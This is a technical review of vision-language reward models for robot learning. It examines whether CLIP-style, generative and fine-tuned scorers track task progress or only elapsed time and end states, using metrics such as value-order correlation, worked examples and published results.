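# Do vision-language rewards track task progress or only end states?

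## What a vision-language reward scores and how it is tested

A vision-language reward is a score for how well images or video satisfy a written instruction, produced by a model trained on images and text. Robotics researchers use these scores to train robots and simulated agents, select good recordings and monitor robots at work. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin et al., 2026) reviews 114 methods for scoring robot behaviour with models of this general kind. All the outputs are called rewards, but some indicate whether a task succeeded, while others indicate how far along it is or which of two attempts went better.

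Reinforcement learning trains a robot or agent by trial and error. A *policy* maps each state to an action. A *reward* is a number attached to a state or an action, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, which most vision-language scorers receive as camera images plus the instruction. An *expert trajectory* is one that completes the task competently.

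Traditionally, engineers write the reward by hand. For the task of putting a bowl on a plate, the formula might combine the distance between the two with a success condition, such as the bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. This works where a simulator or sensors supply the positions, but every new task needs a new formula. Rewarding only the finished task is simpler, but Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that such a reward doesn't show whether an action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work. This limitation has led to interest in scores that follow task progress, the fraction of the instructed task completed at a given moment, from 0 to 1.

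### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest and simplest kind is image-text similarity. CLIP, a model from 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both turn their input into an embedding, a list of numbers in a shared space. Its training pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took the closeness of the two embeddings as the reward, measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

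$$R(s)=\frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{v}(s)}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}(s)\rVert}$$

Here **t** is the embedding of the instruction and **v**(*s*) is the embedding of the image that shows state *s*. For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, an instruction at (1, 0) and an image at (3, 4) would give 3 / (1 × 5) = 0.6. The result lies between −1 and 1, but the formula doesn't define which value means "finished". The basic version also scores each image without any record of what came before.

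A generative vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text, so a researcher can ask it for a number. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), Ma, Hejna and colleagues asked for a completion percentage from 0 to 100 for each of 30 frames per video. In *RoboReward* (2026), Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues asked instead for one grade per video, from 1 (the final state shows no goal-relevant change) to 5 (the final state satisfies every requirement).

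A model can also score a video without writing a number. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) suspected that open models understand video better than they handle numerals. Their method, *TOPReward*, gives the model the statement that a video shows a robot completing the task and takes the logarithm of the probability that the next word is "True". Repeating this on longer and longer stretches of the same video produces a curve. Because the statement is only about completion, the curve tracks progress only if the probability of "True" rises gradually while the robot is still working.

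The third kind of scorer is a vision-language model trained further on labeled robot video. The labels strongly affect what it learns to measure. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) gave frame *t* of an expert trajectory with *T* frames the progress label *t*/*T*. This method requires only time stamps, but it has no sensible counterpart for a failed attempt. They therefore added comparisons between whole attempts, as well as partly reversed videos with falling labels. Lee and colleagues instead trained their own models on videos that each have a single grade for how the episode ends.

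### What a score might follow

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf. It grasps the cup, carries it part of the way and drops it. A score that tracks the task state rises while the robot carries the cup and falls when the cup drops. A score that tracks only the end state stays low throughout because no frame shows the cup on the shelf. In a successful attempt, it would jump at the last moment. A score that tracks elapsed time keeps rising after the drop.

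In training, an end-state score correctly rates the final result but gives the robot no guidance during the attempt. A score that rises with time rewards the robot just for time passing, even after the cup has fallen to the floor.

Each kind of scorer has a plausible shortcut that doesn't require judging task progress. An image-text similarity reward compares a single image with a sentence that usually describes the finished scene, so it may respond mainly to the end state. A generative model that receives frames in chronological order can produce a plausible series of percentages by increasing the number with each frame. For a model trained on *t*/*T* labels, the target on every expert trajectory is elapsed time itself. A given scorer may not take its shortcut, but tests need to rule it out.

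Successful demonstrations are a poor test of whether a reward tracks progress or only end states, because the last frame is the latest, the most advanced and the only one that shows the task finished. Zhang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with only smooth, successful demonstrations cannot show whether a model distinguishes progress from elapsed time.

The elapsed-time baseline, which ignores the images and outputs the fraction of the video that has passed, is therefore a useful control. If it does well on a test, a scorer can pass that test without using the images.

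Earlier research on ordinary video used a similar idea. In *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* (2023), de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues tested neural networks that predict what percentage of an activity has been completed. Their frame-counting baseline gave frame *i* the average progress of the training videos at frame *i*. When trained on full videos, no network beat this baseline on a collection of sports and everyday activities or on cooking videos, and two beat it slightly on recordings of gallbladder surgery. When the researchers replaced every frame with random noise, the networks with memory still came close to the baseline on the first two collections, because they could count frames. These were small networks without language, and the result does not by itself carry over to current models, but it shows that a model can easily produce a progress score without using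 what the images show. The elapsed-time baseline is a stronger control than frame counting because it also uses the length of the video.

### Four tests

The most direct test is to correlate the reward's scores with the true progress at each frame. Researchers get the true progress from the simulator's internal state or by marking where each subtask ends, as Chen and colleagues did for their real-robot recordings. They usually report Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the scores rise in a straight line with true progress, 0 when the two have no linear relation, and −1 when the scores fall in a straight line as progress rises. These progress labels are hard to obtain. Correlation also stays the same if every score is shifted by the same amount, so some studies report the average error as well.

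The most common test needs no progress labels. Value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma and colleagues introduced together with their method of scoring shuffled frames, measures whether the scores rise along an expert trajectory. It is Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames:

$$\mathrm{VOC}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-m)(i-m)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-m)^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}(i-m)^2}},\qquad m=\frac{n+1}{2}$$

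*R<sub>i</sub>* is the rank of frame *i*'s score among the *n* scores, counting from the lowest. Equal scores share the average of their ranks. A VOC of 1 means that every frame scores higher than the one before it, and a VOC of −1 means that every frame scores lower. VOC depends only on the ranks, so how fast the scores rise does not affect it.

Published VOC values are not always comparable. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) uses the Spearman form and assigns 0 to a score that never changes, because the formula would otherwise divide zero by zero. The Robometer study uses the name VOC for a Pearson correlation with time. Successive scores of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 1 give a VOC of 1 in the Spearman form and 0.79 in the Pearson form. The treatment of ties also matters, because breaking them in frame order would give a completely flat score a perfect VOC.

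A model can also have a higher VOC but be less accurate. On Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings, Chen and colleagues obtained a slightly higher VOC from a larger model than from a smaller one (0.890 against 0.874), but the larger model's average error was also higher (0.191 against 0.163). They warn that VOC measures only temporal ordering. A score that ignores the instruction can still do well on it. The statistic has nonetheless been used as a training signal. In *Rank-Then-Act* (2026), the agent's only reward is the Spearman correlation between a frozen scorer's outputs and the time stamps over a sliding window.

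Success-failure separation measures whether successful attempts finish with higher scores than failed ones. Liu and colleagues average each score over the last 2 per cent of the video, pair every successful attempt with every failed attempt at the same task, and calculate the share of pairs in which the success scores strictly higher. Random scoring would get about one half, and giving every ending the same score would get 0 because ties don't count. Other studies report the average gap between the two groups, or Kendall's τ<sub>a</sub>, which is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of incorrectly ordered pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Random scoring and identical scores both give a τ<sub>a</sub> of around 0.

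The fourth test uses shuffled frames. The researcher presents the frames of a successful video in random order, collects a score for each, puts the frames back in sequence and computes the VOC. Shuffling prevents the model from inferring time from a frame's position in the input. Ma and colleagues also supply the first frame as an anchor, because many videos look physically plausible backwards and the model could not otherwise tell the direction. The procedure requires the whole recording, so it is better suited to checking stored videos than to supervising a robot in motion.

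### Six frames

To illustrate the tests, consider two attempts by the robot with the cup, each recorded in six evenly spaced frames. In the successful run, true progress rises in equal steps. In the failed run, the robot drops the cup after the fourth frame, and true progress falls back to the credit for reaching the cup. Three idealised scorers rate both runs: an end-state detector that outputs 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, the elapsed-time baseline, and a perfect tracker whose scores equal true progress.

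| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress and perfect tracker, successful run | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| True progress and perfect tracker, failed run | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| End-state detector, successful run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| End-state detector, failed run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elapsed-time baseline, either run | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

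The end-state detector does not measure progress, yet its VOC on the successful run is 0.65. Its five zeros share rank 3 and its final score has rank 6. With *m* = 3.5, the numerator of the formula is 7.5 and the denominator is √(7.5 × 17.5), or about 11.46.

For a video of *n* frames in which only the last one shows the finished task, the same calculation gives √(3/(*n* + 1)). The same detector therefore scores 0.43 at 15 frames and 0.31 at 30. Recordings that continue after the task is done raise the VOC. If the last six of 30 frames show the cup on the shelf, the detector scores 0.69. The Robometer study found that operators in some datasets stopped recording several frames after the task was complete. A scorer that registers nothing until the end can therefore still have a moderately high VOC.

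The elapsed-time baseline has a VOC of 1 on the successful run, the same as the perfect tracker. Liang, Lin and colleagues also report a VOC of 1.000 for this baseline on their real-robot benchmark. But the baseline gives the final frame of both runs a score of 1, whether the cup is on the shelf or on the floor. On the failed run, its Pearson correlation with true progress is only 0.31 (the match with the detector's figure at 30 frames is a coincidence), and its Spearman correlation is 0.33.

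On the failed run, the perfect tracker has a VOC of 0.33, while the baseline again has a VOC of 1. When progress can be lost, a faithful score should have a low VOC, so a high VOC is a warning sign.

Shuffling the frames removes the baseline's advantage. If the frames arrive in the order 4, 1, 6, 3, 5, 2, the baseline still assigns them steadily rising values, and its VOC is −0.03 once the frames are put back in order. Its average VOC over all possible shuffles is 0. The other two scorers score each frame by its content, so their values don't change.

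| Scorer | VOC, successful run | VOC after shuffling, successful run | Final scores, success and failure | Pearson correlation with true progress, failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state detector | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 and 0 | undefined |
| Elapsed-time baseline | 1 | 0 on average | 1 and 1 | 0.31 |
| Perfect tracker | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0.2 | 1 |

No single test separates the three hypotheses. The baseline matches the tracker on VOC with ordered frames, and the end-state detector matches it on success-failure separation. The shuffled test gives three different values here, but a middling value can have more than one cause. A noisy tracker that scored the successful run 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.8, 1 and 0.6 would have a VOC of 0.66, close to the detector's 0.65. Shuffling also hides only a frame's position in the input. If the arm always withdraws at the end of a recording, a scorer can tell from the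 picture that a frame is late, order the frames perfectly, and later give a high score to a robot that withdraws its arm from a dropped cup.

Correlation with true progress on the failed run comes closest to a decisive test. It requires frame-by-frame labels and a video that contains a setback, because on the successful run this measure also gives the baseline a 1. It cannot identify the end-state detector, which correctly scores every frame of the failed run 0. Correlation is undefined for constant scores, so the test cannot distinguish this detector from a broken scorer stuck at 0.5. Correlation also doesn't measure the level of the scores. A scorer that tracked both runs exactly, but multiplied its scores for the successful run by 0.2, would correlate perfectly with true progress on each run and give both a final score of 0.2.

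VOC and success-failure separation together distinguish the three ideal scorers, but a real model may not match any of them. For example, suppose a scorer outputs the average of the elapsed-time baseline and the end-state detector. On the successful run it gives 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, for a VOC of 1. On the failed run it ends at 0.5, below the successful run's final score. This scorer does as well as the perfect tracker on both tests, even though its score still rises when the cup falls.

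## Image-text similarity rewards on simulated tasks

Researchers have mostly tested image-text similarity rewards in simulators. They first compared the similarity scores with success labels. Later, they plotted the scores against true progress or counted how often the scores ranked two moments correctly.

### Labels of success

Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP scores to train a simulated humanoid robot on poses such as kneeling, sitting in the lotus position and doing the splits. The simulator has no built-in reward for these poses, so one of the researchers labeled images from many stages of a training run as goal or non-goal. For kneeling, a goal image had to show the robot with both knees on the floor, neither losing its balance nor kneeling in the air.

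They then calculated the EPIC distance, which measures how much two reward functions disagree. With yes-or-no labels it depends only on Pearson's correlation ρ between scores and labels:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_{\text{label}}}{\sigma_{\text{score}}}\left(\bar R_{\text{goal}}-\bar R_{\text{non-goal}}\right)$$

The two σ are standard deviations, and the bracketed term is the average score of goal images minus that of the other images. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement.

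Such labels cannot show progress. A robot halfway to its knees and a robot standing upright both count as non-goal, and the distance does not depend on which of them scores higher. A score that rises gradually even gets a larger distance, because differences among unfinished states increase σ<sub>score</sub>. On the successful six-frame run with the cup, the end-state detector has a distance of 0, while the perfect tracker has a correlation of 0.65 with the labels and a distance of 0.42.

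The human labels show how well CLIP separates finished from unfinished poses. For kneeling, the distance between CLIP's rewards and the labels shrank steadily as the CLIP model grew, and only the largest of the four models could train a robot to kneel. The robot never fully learned to cross its arms or put its hands on its hips. The researchers suspect that CLIP cannot tell these poses from ordinary standing.

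Rocamonde and colleagues came closer to testing progress by plotting the score against a physical quantity in two classic control problems. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, the score was highest with the pole upright and fell as it tilted either way. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach a flag on a hilltop, the score peaked in roughly the right place, but the curve leading up to the peak was irregular. The curve became smooth after they rendered the scene with realistic textures and applied a correction called goal-baseline regularization.

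The correction uses a second sentence that describes the scene in its neutral state, here "a car in the mountain". With **s**, **g** and **b** as the embeddings of the image, the goal sentence and the neutral sentence, all scaled to length 1, the reward becomes

$$R=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf{s}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{g}\right\rVert^2$$

where *L* is the line through **b** and **g**. At α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine. A larger α removes more of the image features that have nothing to do with the difference between the two sentences.

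These cases are easy because a single quantity determines the state and is plainly visible in the image. Even here, position does not quite match progress. The car's engine is too weak to climb directly, so the car must first back up the opposite slope, and a score that follows its position falls during this step.

### Curves against true progress

Meta-World, a collection of simulated table-top tasks for a robot arm, is a harder test. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) plotted several rewards against true progress along an expert trajectory for each of three Meta-World tasks. They measured progress by how far the robot had pulled out a drawer, how close a soccer ball was to a goal, and how close a cube was to a hole.

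CLIP scored images against sentences such as "The drawer is opened." Its scores were noisy on all three tasks, as were those of BLIP-2, a newer image-text model. Another baseline used a small network trained to reproduce the 0-to-1 ratings that the generative model Gemini-Pro gave single images. On the drawer task, this network's output stayed at zero throughout the run, even when the drawer was open. Wang and colleagues think most of its training ratings were 0, so it could keep its error low by always predicting 0.

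Their own method asks for comparisons instead. Gemini-Pro receives two images from the agent's experience and picks the one that better achieves the goal, or declares no preference. A network then learns a reward *r* for single images by fitting

$$P(\text{image 1 is better})=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}}$$

to these choices. The resulting curves followed true progress more closely than the network trained on ratings. They were still noisy, with many local dips, and for sweeping the highest reward did not fall where progress was greatest. The comparisons themselves were most reliable for images far apart in true progress. As the gap narrowed, Gemini-Pro made more mistakes and declined to choose more often, so its help was weakest for the small steps that a progress reward has to register.

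The set-up favoured all of these scorers. Wang and colleagues aimed the camera at the object, started the gripper close to it and made the robot transparent in the images. With the arm transparent, a scorer can't use its pose to guess how late a frame is, but the curves also can't show whether a reward gives credit for reaching or grasping. And since the expert run contains no setback, a steadily rising curve could reflect elapsed time rather than progress.

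*Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran the same test with a method called ERL-VLM, which returns to rating single images but uses a few verbal grades, such as Bad, Average and Good, and corrects for the large share of Bad ratings early in training. On the same three Meta-World tasks, the CLIP reward was again noisy and poorly aligned with progress. Rewards learned from comparisons and from grades both rose along the expert runs, and the grade-based reward was smoother and closer to true progress. The evidence is again a set of curves, with no correlation coefficient.

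The middle grade can capture partial completion, as when Gemini rated a slightly open drawer Average. The grades are less reliable at the boundary between success and failure. Luu and colleagues asked for ratings of the same expert runs ten times and checked the Good and Bad ratings against the simulator. About 90 per cent were correct for sweeping, but only 65 per cent for the drawer and 67 per cent for soccer. Some of the drawer errors may come from the simulator's threshold for "open". With two or four grades instead of three, Gemini sometimes gave the drawer a bad rating when it was already open.

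They also used ALFRED, a simulated household with multi-step tasks. In one example, the robot has to cool a tomato in a fridge and take it out again. Gemini rated putting the tomato in the fridge as Good, a grade the prompt reserved for a completed task.

For CLIP itself, a small benchmark supplies figures. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, took frames at 0, 33, 66 and 100 per cent completion from six successful simulated episodes. Their score combines similarity to the goal sentence with a penalty for resembling the first frame:

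$$\Phi(s)=0.7\cos(\text{image},\text{goal text})-0.3\cos(\text{image},\text{first image})$$

The score rose from the first frame to the last in all six episodes. It rose on 13 of the 18 steps between neighbouring frames, but at every step in only two episodes. Random scores would rise on about nine steps and put four frames in the right order once in 24 tries, so the score contains some information about the middle of a task, though it is much better at distinguishing the end from the beginning.

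Part of that success comes from the penalty, which rewards any visible departure from the starting scene, even if the robot has knocked the cube off the table. The researchers accept that the penalty treats backward steps unevenly because, they argue, episodes always move forward from the initial state, but that isn't true when the robot loses progress.

### Why the middle of a task is hard to score

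CLIP's training explains much of this. For an image *o* and its caption *l*, the loss, known as InfoNCE, is

$$-\log\frac{e^{S(o,l)}}{\text{average of } e^{S(o',l)} \text{ over the batch}}$$

where *S* is the similarity of the two embeddings and *o′* runs over images in the same training batch. The loss is low when the caption fits its own image better than the others. Take the caption "The drawer is opened" in a batch of street scenes, meals and dogs. A picture of a half-open drawer already beats nearly all the competition. The training has little reason to place a fully open drawer above a half-open one, and still less to space the two according to how far the drawer has moved.

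A goal sentence also does not indicate whether a gripper on the handle of a closed drawer is better than one in mid-air, and an action sentence does not solve this. The Reward-Zero study also tested a pipeline in which a generative model describes each image and a text encoder compares the description with the goal. When the goal was an action, such as opening the drawer by its handle, the descriptions echoed it even at 0 per cent completion.

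Small objects are another problem. In the peg-insertion task of the Reward-Zero benchmark, the peg is about seven pixels long in the image that CLIP receives. CLIP processes the image in patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so the whole movement that determines success can take place inside one patch.

Features unrelated to the task may also change the score more than progress does. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) embedded images from five Meta-World tasks, each seen from three camera positions, and the embeddings clustered by camera position, not by task. During a successful run of a button-pressing task, similarity rewards oscillated and sometimes dropped as the robot approached the button. The same happened with LIV and FuRL, two methods that adapt the embeddings for use as rewards.

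Zhou and colleagues retrained the image encoder on 500 images from several viewpoints and split each task into stages. They kept mainly the part of each embedding that lies along the direction from a stage's start image to its goal image. The stages provide reference points for the middle of the task, which a one-sentence task description doesn't, but someone has to collect or generate the intermediate goal images.

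### Training on the order of frames

Recordings of successful attempts offer another source of guidance, since later frames are usually closer to the goal. Several training losses turn this regularity into a reward, and the triplet loss is the simplest. It takes the instruction *l*, an earlier frame and a later frame from the same video:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=\max\bigl(0,\;S(o_{\text{early}},l)-S(o_{\text{late}},l)+0.3\bigr)$$

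Suppose the early frame has a similarity of 0.20 to the instruction and the late frame has 0.25. The loss is 0.20 − 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.25, so training lowers the early frame's similarity and raises the late frame's. If the similarities become 0.10 and 0.45, the gap exceeds the margin of 0.3, so the loss is 0 and this pair has no further effect. If the early frame instead had 0.25 and the late frame 0.20, the loss would be 0.35.

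The triplet loss uses the same margin for neighbouring frames as for the first and last frames. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so at most seven frames can all be at least 0.3 apart, and in a longer video some pairs always have a nonzero loss. The loss therefore trains the model to order frames but largely doesn't determine how much progress separates them.

Time-contrastive losses turn the comparison into a multiple-choice problem. In the version with text, the candidates are a late frame, an early frame from the same video and a frame from a different video:

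$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}=-\log\frac{e^{S(o_{\text{late}},l)}}{e^{S(o_{\text{late}},l)}+e^{S(o_{\text{early}},l)}+e^{S(o_{\text{other}},l)}}$$

The fraction is the probability of choosing the late frame as the match for the sentence. This loss never quite reaches zero. Unlike the triplet formula, it also gives the model a reason to use the instruction, because the third candidate, an unrelated video, raises the loss if it matches the sentence well. The original version has no text and makes frames close together in time more similar than frames far apart. R3M, an earlier method for training visual representations for robots, combines the two ideas.

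Value-based losses come from reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from there on. The similarity between a frame and the goal *g* plays the role of this value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}}=(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{mean}\bigl[-S(o_1,g)\bigr]+\log\,\mathrm{mean}\bigl[e^{\,S(o_k,g)+1-\gamma S(o_{k+1},g)}\bigr]$$

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards, *o*<sub>1</sub> is the first frame of a clip, and *o<sub>k</sub>* and *o*<sub>*k*+1</sub> are successive frames. The first term raises the value of the starting frame. The second term grows when the value does not increase enough from one frame to the next. Its exponent is zero when *S*(*o<sub>k</sub>*, *g*) = γ*S*(*o*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, *g*) − 1, which corresponds to a reward of −1 for every frame before the goal.

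*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) defines *S* as the cosine divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 and a cosine of 1 at the goal, the exponent is zero for every pair if the cosine is 0.8 one frame before the goal, 0.62 two frames before and 0.46 three frames before. The ideal score depends only on the number of frames left, which on an expert trajectory of known length is the total number of frames minus those elapsed.

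LIV (Language-Image Value learning) adds this loss to CLIP's. Ma and colleagues show that if every training video consists of its final frame repeated, the value loss with a sentence as the goal equals InfoNCE, CLIP's loss, up to a constant. They also point out that further training with CLIP's loss alone uses only the last frame of each video, aligning it with the video's description.

In LIV's final form, the value loss orders the frames relative to the last image, and InfoNCE aligns that image with the sentence, so earlier frames are linked to the sentence only through the last one. Ma and colleagues started from CLIP's weights and trained on about 90,000 annotated clips of people working in kitchens. The model can also score robot videos, although those clips showed no robots.

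### Six objectives on one model

R3M and LIV differ in training data and starting model, so comparing the published systems cannot show which loss works best. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) compared losses while keeping everything else as constant as they could. They fine-tuned the base version of SigLIP2, an image-text model similar to CLIP, with six objectives on the same 132 expert trajectories from Meta-World, three for each training task. Three cameras filmed every trajectory. They held out button-pressing, drawer-opening and door-opening for testing.

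The first test used 10,000 pairs of moments per task, drawn from random and suboptimal runs. A model had to give the higher score to the moment with the higher simulator reward, so guessing would be right half the time. The second test measured VOC on 50 expert trajectories per task.

| Training objective | Pair accuracy, average | VOC, average | VOC, button | VOC, drawer | VOC, door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
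| None (untuned SigLIP2) | 46.9% | −0.18 | −0.56 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| Time-contrastive with text | 65.9% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| R3M | 66.4% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Value-based with text | 58.1% | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.31 |
| Value-based with text and images | 56.1% | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
| LIV | 52.1% | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| Triplet | 68.9% | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

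The columns for single tasks use the average score from the three cameras. The overall averages also include each camera separately.

Without fine-tuning, similarity did not track progress on these tasks. Its pair accuracy was slightly below chance, and on button-pressing its score tended to fall as the expert completed the task. VOC on button-pressing also varied widely with viewpoint, from −0.73 with one camera to −0.12 with another for the same behaviour. One possible reason is that the approaching arm hides the button.

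Training on frame order helped considerably. The triplet loss scored highest on both averages, but it beat R3M and the time-contrastive loss by only 0.01 to 0.02 in VOC, far less than the variation between trajectories. Its lead over LIV was much clearer, with a pair accuracy of 68.9 per cent against LIV's 52.1 per cent (Kendall's τ<sub>a</sub> of 0.38 and 0.04).

The comparison supports the conclusion that the more elaborate losses have no advantage when data are scarce and the starting model is the same. It does not test LIV as published. Roy and colleagues included a value loss with the sentence as its goal, which LIV's final form leaves out, and trained on a tiny fraction of LIV's original data. The objective was also unstable at the learning rate used for the other methods, so they used a tenth of that rate. Their version of R3M also lacks the original's small scoring network.

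On door-opening, VOC fell sharply for every objective. None did much better than the untuned model, and both purely value-based versions had clearly negative VOC. Roy and colleagues conclude that tasks with several steps need better-adapted methods. Having several steps can't be the whole explanation, because they also class drawer-opening as a task in which the robot must first reach an object and then manipulate it, and the triplet loss reached 0.90 there. The wording of the instructions may have contributed, since the test instruction differed only in the verb from the training instruction "close the door with a revolving joint". But the drawer had a similar pair of instructions, so wording is at most part of the explanation.

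Pair accuracy on the door stayed between 63 and 65 per cent for the triplet loss, depending on the camera. Random and suboptimal runs probably spend much of their time approaching the door or missing it, and a model that recognises when the gripper is near the handle can rank many pairs from these runs correctly. An expert run also includes the swing of the door, where nearness to the handle no longer helps. A model can therefore do fairly well on random and suboptimal runs and still order an expert run almost at random.

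The pair test has an advantage over VOC. Later moments in a random run are not reliably better, so a score that follows elapsed time would gain little. However, the pair test's reference is the simulator's hand-written reward, which does not measure task progress alone. Wang and colleagues note that Meta-World's reward for sweeping includes credit for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do. Neither test checks whether the model uses the instruction, which favors the triplet loss because its formula never compares one task with another.

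### When later frames are not better

All of these losses assume that a later frame is closer to the goal. This is mostly true of scripted experts in a simulator, but often not of ordinary video. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* that an action may finish before its clip ends, that the remaining frames may show something else, and that people make detours. Training then associates the sentence describing the action with whatever comes last.

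They tested the consequence on a kitchen video in which a person opens a cupboard and then does something else. With the instruction "open cupboard", the rewards from R3M and from DecisionNCE, a related method, kept rising after the cupboard was open. Their own method, AcTOL, makes frames that are close in time match the sentence about equally well, but does not require later frames to match better. Its reward peaked when the cupboard was open and fell as the next action began. In two more clips, a person and a robot each perform an action and then its opposite, and only AcTOL's reward rose and fell with the instructed action.

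The curves of R3M and DecisionNCE look like those of a score that measures elapsed time, though they cover only a few selected clips. Neither method receives a time stamp when it scores a frame, so the continued rise must come from something visible in the images.

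## Generative Value Learning and the ordering of shuffled frames

In November 2024, Ma and colleagues published Generative Value Learning (GVL), the shuffled-frame method for which they proposed VOC. Several later studies used VOC without shuffling the frames, which makes a high VOC much weaker evidence that a score tracks progress.

### From frames to percentages

GVL requires no training. Ma and colleagues mainly used Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro and reduced every video to 30 frames. The prompt gives the task instruction and shows the first frame, labelled as 0 per cent complete. The frames to be scored follow in random order, which the prompt mentions twice. For each frame, the model writes a short description and then the percentage of the task completed.

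The model writes all its answers in one pass, so each percentage can depend on every frame and on the answers already written:

$$v_{\sigma(k)}=\mathrm{VLM}\bigl(l,\;o_1;\;o_{\sigma(1)},\dots,o_{\sigma(n)};\;v_{\sigma(1)},\dots,v_{\sigma(k-1)}\bigr)$$

Here *l* is the instruction, *o*<sub>1</sub> is the first frame, σ is the random order and *v* is the percentage.

For the successful run with the cup, frames in the order 4, 1, 6, 3, 5, 2 should get progress scores of 60, 0, 100, 40, 80 and 20. The model can't produce these scores by counting upwards.

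The prompt can also include example frames from other videos, shuffled and labeled with their correct percentages. For expert trajectories, these percentages are *t*/*T* labels like those in the Robometer study, so the model still learns elapsed time from them.

On RT-1, a set of demonstrations by human operators, GVL reached an average VOC of 0.74 when the model saw all the frames together. When the same model scored the frames one at a time, the average was −0.08. The result therefore shows that the model could place frames relative to one another, but not that it could judge progress from a single frame. In a failed attempt, the most advanced frame might still get a high percentage.

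### Why ordered frames produce rising scores

Ma and colleagues also ran the method without shuffling the frames. The percentages then rose steadily on almost every video, whether or not the robot was doing well. Plotted together, the curves from many videos fell onto a few straight rising lines. With shuffled frames, the curves varied from video to video.

The rising scores also had little to do with the instruction. For 13 tasks with a two-armed robot, the researchers paired each task's videos with all 13 instructions. Without the shuffle, VOC was high even when the instruction described a different task. With the shuffle, the matching instruction gave the highest VOC for 9 of the 13 tasks, when about one would be expected by chance. For many of the mismatched pairs, the model refused to give percentages because the frames had nothing to do with the instruction. These refusals show that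 the model used the instruction, but not that it can measure progress on the task.

Ma and colleagues suspect that training is the cause. Models learn to caption videos and answer questions about them from frames in their natural order, so order itself may become a cue. Basing each answer on the earlier ones probably adds to the problem, because after 0, 10, 20 and 30, the number 40 is likely whatever the next frame shows. The researchers chose this design to keep the values consistent, and they note that a model that has already written 50 per cent is unlikely to write it again. But if the robot has stopped moving, repeating 50 per cent is correct. Their experiments do not separate the two possible causes.

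A year later, *OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.5 on ordered frames and found that these newer models still relied too much on the order, so all its other tests used shuffled frames.

As an alternative to shuffling, Schroeder, Biza and colleagues (2025), in *ROVER*, kept the frames in order but split the task into subtasks and gave the model only three frames at a time: the first frame of the current subtask, the previous frame and the new one. They tested this on 543 simulated videos of 27 kitchen tasks. To get imperfect attempts, they inserted random actions into expert trajectories and sometimes let the robot recover. They calculated true progress from distances, such as those from the gripper to the object and from the object to its target.

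ROVER's estimates correlated better with true progress than GVL's did, whether GVL's frames were shuffled or in order. Schroeder and colleagues also found that when the robot departed from expert behaviour and the models had to reason over a long series of frames, they most often described things that hadn't happened. Input length therefore seems to be part of the problem, and shuffling the frames doesn't shorten the input.

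### Results on robot recordings

The first large test of GVL covered 1,000 trajectories, 20 from each of 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment. Where a dataset had no written instructions, Ma and colleagues used the last frame as the goal. Most VOC values were clearly positive. LIV, the image-text model trained on kitchen videos, gave essentially random scores when the goal was a sentence but came close to GVL when the goal was an image. Image goals are easier for an embedding model because later frames usually look more like the last one.

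Averages for individual datasets differed widely, and for some of them the choice of model mattered more than the recordings:

| Dataset | VOC with Gemini-1.5-Pro | VOC with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Bridge | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| QT-Opt | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| DROID | −0.01 | not listed |
| UIUC D3Field | −0.70 | 0.54 |
| RoboNet | −0.85 | 0.24 |
| DLR grid clamp | −1.00 | −1.00 |

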